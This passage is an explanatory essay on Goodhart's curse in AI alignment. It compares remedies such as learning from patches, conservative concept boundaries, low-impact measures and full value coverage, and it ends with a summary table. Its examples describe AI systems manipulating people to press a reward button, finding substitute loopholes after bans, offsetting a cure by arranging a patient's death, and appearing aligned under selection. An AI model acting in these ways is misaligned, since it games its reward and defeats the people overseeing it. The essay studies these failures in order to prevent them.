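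The simplest rule that fits the patches may be the right one: "don't break vases" is simpler than a separate ban for each colour of vase. But if people reward an AI by pressing a button, "make people press the button" is often a simpler explanation of the rewards than what they were trying to teach. A preference for simplicity then leads the AI to manipulate them.

Two years later Armstrong applied the idea to both Goodhart's law and nearest unblocked strategy. He argued that an AI differs from an employee with a bad target. An employer who can't measure success controls the employee with something measurable, such as the share price, and making that target more complicated only creates more ways to cheat. With an AI, the difficulty is to *define* what people want, and because the definition is the AI's own goal, it can include the designers' doubts.

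Armstrong's example is a robot on a grid that loses a point for every turn before it reaches a flag. Its designers add a penalty of 100 for running over a baby, but the robot drives over some vases that they also valued. Armstrong proposes treating the baby as one example of things not to crush. From a few labelled objects, the robot learns that people value about one object in six, at a tenth of the baby's value. Crushing an unknown object then lowers the expected score by 10 × 1/6, or about 1.7 points, so the robot goes round it if the detour takes one extra turn but not if it takes two. The best route takes nine turns and crushes two unknown objects, for an expected score of about −12.3.

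The designers might also underestimate how much they care. In another version, they value one object in three but first estimate one in twelve. They raise the estimate to one in nine and then to one in six, and stop there. The robot notices that their corrections keep falling short and raises its own estimate to one in three. A detour of three turns is now worthwhile, and the robot's new route crushes only one unknown object.

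This remedy addresses the error shared by harmful extremes and harmful substitutes, a score that ignores something people value. On the grid, the robot has only a proportion to learn, and it is less clear how far the remedy extends beyond that case. Armstrong wants an AI to handle kinds of uncertainty that nobody has thought of yet, and he says that no Goodhart problem will remain if designers account for all their uncertainty well. His claim depends mostly on that condition, and in the comments he calls this part of the post aspirational and underdeveloped.

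Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes on AI alignment, asked how the AI would discover a mistake about which its designers had expressed no doubt. He also worried that an AI with a permanently vague goal could waste enormous resources on things people might value but don't. If people had to be able to shut it down to prevent this, most of the protection would come from that ability. Armstrong accepted that the vagueness would never fully go away. He considered the waste acceptable if maximising a precise but wrong goal would probably end in disaster.

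Another reader, Charlie Steiner, found what he called a "nearest unblocked model" problem in the remedy itself. An AI searching for the model that best predicts people's behaviour may choose a microscopic simulation of their bodies, which doesn't represent what they want. If the designers exclude that model, the next most accurate one may be almost the same. The designers then have the same difficulty banning bad models of people as they had banning bad plans.

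Armstrong later worked on *concept extrapolation*, which he discussed in a 2022 interview on the AXRP podcast (episode 18). The problem is how to extend a concept sensibly when circumstances change. Physicists had to do this with "mass" when they adopted special relativity, and an image classifier has to do it with "hot dog" when someone invents a new combination of sausage and bread. Learning from patches depends on the same ability, since the next harmful plan may look nothing like the earlier ones.

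### Approved examples in place of bans

Bans leave everything they don't cover available. A designer can reverse this by showing the system approved examples and having it stay close to them. In Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, Yudkowsky illustrates this with a category that includes 3, 5, 13 and 19 but not 4, 14 or 28. The simplest rule that fits is "odd numbers", which also admits 9⁹⁹⁹. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" is narrower, and "primes from 3 to 19" is narrower still. A list of the four approved numbers is the narrowest, but it never allows anything new.

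His practical example is an AI that has to make a safe burrito after seeing five burritos and five other things. If none of the examples contained botulinum toxin, the simplest rule that fits them need not exclude it. The designers could add a poisoned burrito to the rejected examples, but the AI might then use ricin. A rule that stays close to the five good burritos excludes both poisons without mentioning either.

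A reader suggested that this amounts to a classifier with a heavy penalty for false positives (things it accepts by mistake). Yudkowsky answered that the examples may be ambiguous in ways the designers don't know about. A training penalty applies only to labelled mistakes, so it would miss the toxin, which nobody labelled.

Conservative planning applies the same idea to methods. The AI makes a burrito by buying ingredients and cooking them, because people normally do it that way, rather than by building a machine to assemble one from molecules. It could also show people any unusual step before taking it.

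Yudkowsky thinks conservative planning might prevent extremes, unforeseen maxima and context disasters. It also helps with substitutes, since unfamiliar options are off limits by default. Its effect on overestimates is less direct. A smaller set of options offers fewer chances for error, but the best-scoring option may still rank first because of noise. Familiar methods can also serve a bad goal. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI that wants smiles and plans conservatively doesn't invent new drugs, but it might use existing ones such as heroin.

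The boundary can also have loopholes. Suppose a search looks for the number with the most divisors among the odd numbers from 3 to 19. It picks 15, which nobody approved and which has four divisors, while each approved number has only two. Although the rule is narrow, the search still finds the least typical number it allows. Narrowing the rule to primes excludes 15 but further reduces the system's freedom. How much safer this makes the system depends on whether the remaining options include anything seriously harmful, and the burrito rule probably leaves fewer such options than a ban on particular poisons.

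### Low impact

A low-impact system tries to do its job while changing as little else as possible. In *Safe impact measure*, Yudkowsky (2015) requires a measure of impact to capture every change people might care about, without counting so many changes that every plan looks high-impact.

Designers can build a low-impact AI without a full account of V. *Low impact versus low side effects* considers an AI that works on a cure for cancer while the temperature of Venus rises by one degree. An AI that avoids *bad* side effects accepts the warming because people would, while a low-impact AI treats it as a disaster because it is a huge physical change. The low-impact AI is harder to use but depends less on which values its designers remembered to specify.

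Arbital's *Low impact* describes a proposed measure that compares the outcome of a plan with the outcome if the AI did nothing, and penalizes the plan in proportion to the expected distance between the two. This penalty can encourage *offsetting*. For example, an AI might cure a patient's cancer and then arrange for the patient to die when the cancer would have killed them, because that brings the world closer to the one in which it did nothing.

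A good impact measure would block the flooded workshop and the galaxy of smiley faces, along with any substitute on that scale. But as Arbital points out, not every harmful extreme has a large effect. If someone asks for one smile, a single molecular smiley face has almost no impact but is worthless. Low impact also doesn't correct an overestimate. An investor who picks the most overrated of ten small projects will be disappointed no matter how little else changes.

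A commenter on *Low impact* on LessWrong expects that training an AI to recognise everything it should avoid would fail. The commenter would worry much less if there were a simple concept that covered everything harmful, left room for important work, and did not "max out in weird edge cases".

A low-impact AI may still act as a kind of maximiser, going to absurd lengths to reduce its impact by a trillionth. Arbital therefore recommends combining low impact with mild optimisation and a small, achievable task. A mild optimiser might paint the car by some easy method that also turns the galaxies pink, and the impact penalty would discourage this. Mild optimisation in turn makes the AI less likely to exploit any flaw in the impact measure. Yudkowsky's preference for several partial remedies fits the view that the failures have partly different causes, although an engineer might also want several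 safeguards against a single cause.

### A goal that covers everything

The most direct remedy is a score that includes everything people value, so that the system has nothing to gain by sacrificing something the score leaves out. Arbital gives the example of an AI that maximises human safety and drives human freedom to zero. It wouldn't eliminate freedom if its score also counted freedom correctly.

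If U = V everywhere, extreme solutions are what people want, and substitute strategies are as good as their scores. The system can still overestimate V if it has to infer it from noisy evidence. The shutdown problem might also remain, as noted earlier.

A score that includes everything that matters can still fail if it combines those things badly. Maximizing the earlier proxy, 1.01a + b, eliminated b even though the proxy included it. Designers would also have to get the trade-offs at least roughly right across all the options the system can reach.

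A weaker rule avoids setting trade-offs by allowing only changes that improve some measures and worsen none. In the budget example, with a and b as the two measures, a system could use the spare units to move from (2, 2) to (8, 2), but would then have to stop because more a would require less b. V ends at 4 out of a possible 5, instead of at zero. But the rule doesn't protect b if nobody measures it. Similarly, in the 2026 experiments by Chen and colleagues, methods that agents developed against a single benchmark did not generalise.

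### Does the curse limit every remedy?

Gordon Worley, who writes about AI alignment, doubts that remedies like these can succeed against very strong optimisation. He argues that to align any AI, people would observe how it behaves, judge whether it has the right values, and adjust it or pick a better one. What they observe is never quite the same as what they want, so selection favours systems that look better aligned than they are. With enough selection, he expects the difference to become disastrous, perhaps without anyone noticing, because everyone is watching the behaviour being measured.

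He applies this to systems that infer people's values from their behaviour and, less confidently, to schemes in which people judge the arguments of competing AIs. Mild optimisation doesn't reassure him, because it shrinks the error without removing it, and he suspects that very mild optimisation is no better than choosing at random.

One commenter objected that Goodhart's curse also applies to buying apples. A shopper who picks the best-looking apple will be slightly disappointed on average, but nobody expects a catastrophe. To show that a particular design will fail badly, Worley would need to explain why its errors are large and why people couldn't correct them in time. Worley answered that he expects AI to improve too fast for people to step in. Another commenter thought that the first superhuman systems might level off well short of unlimited power, so an imperfect remedy could be good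 enough.

Another objection is that disappointment itself does no harm. An AI that only reports which of two plans is better, without estimating how good either is, can't be disappointed because it expects nothing. Yet it would choose the same plans as an AI that does make estimates. The objection holds when all the estimates are equally noisy, but not in cases like the earlier one, where bad actions won nine times out of ten. An AI that compared plans using that same evidence, without correcting for the noise, would make the same bad choices.

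Worley says mild optimisation could help if it put a finite limit on the error however strong the optimiser was. Taylor's theorem puts such a limit on the average hidden cost. A quantilizer can also do better than chance, because it picks from the higher-scoring actions among those a person might sensibly take. The remaining disagreement is about Taylor's assumptions, mainly whether anyone can find a trusted distribution whose hidden costs are low and stay low over many decisions. Neither Worley's general argument nor Taylor's proof settles that question.

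The remedies also treat different failures. With a good prior, the Bayesian correction removes overestimates caused by noise, but it doesn't help with the budget proxy, which had no noise to correct. Low impact blocks large extremes but leaves ordinary overestimates in place.

| Remedy | Overestimates | Harmful extremes | Bad substitutes after a ban | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian correction | Removes those caused by noise | No effect if the definition is wrong | No effect if the definition is wrong | Wrong prior or noise level |
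| Quantilizer | Limits the hidden cost, but some disappointment remains | Keeps them rare if people rarely choose them | Puts one limit on all of them together | Choice of trusted distribution, repeated decisions |
| Uncertainty about the goal | Reduces those caused by ignorance of T | Helps until the system is sure of T | Helps until the system is sure of T | Errors in defining T |
| Patches as evidence | Little direct effect on noise | Helps if the system infers the missing value | Helps if the system infers the purpose of the ban | Wrong generalisation |
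| Approved examples | Fewer options, so fewer chances for error | Excludes unfamiliar ones | Excludes unfamiliar ones | Loopholes in the boundary |
| Low impact | No direct effect | Blocks large ones only | Blocks large ones only | Offsetting, flaws in the measure |
| Full coverage of value | Removes errors of definition, but not noise | Makes the top-scoring extreme desirable | Removes the reason to prefer a bad one | Specifying or learning V accurately |
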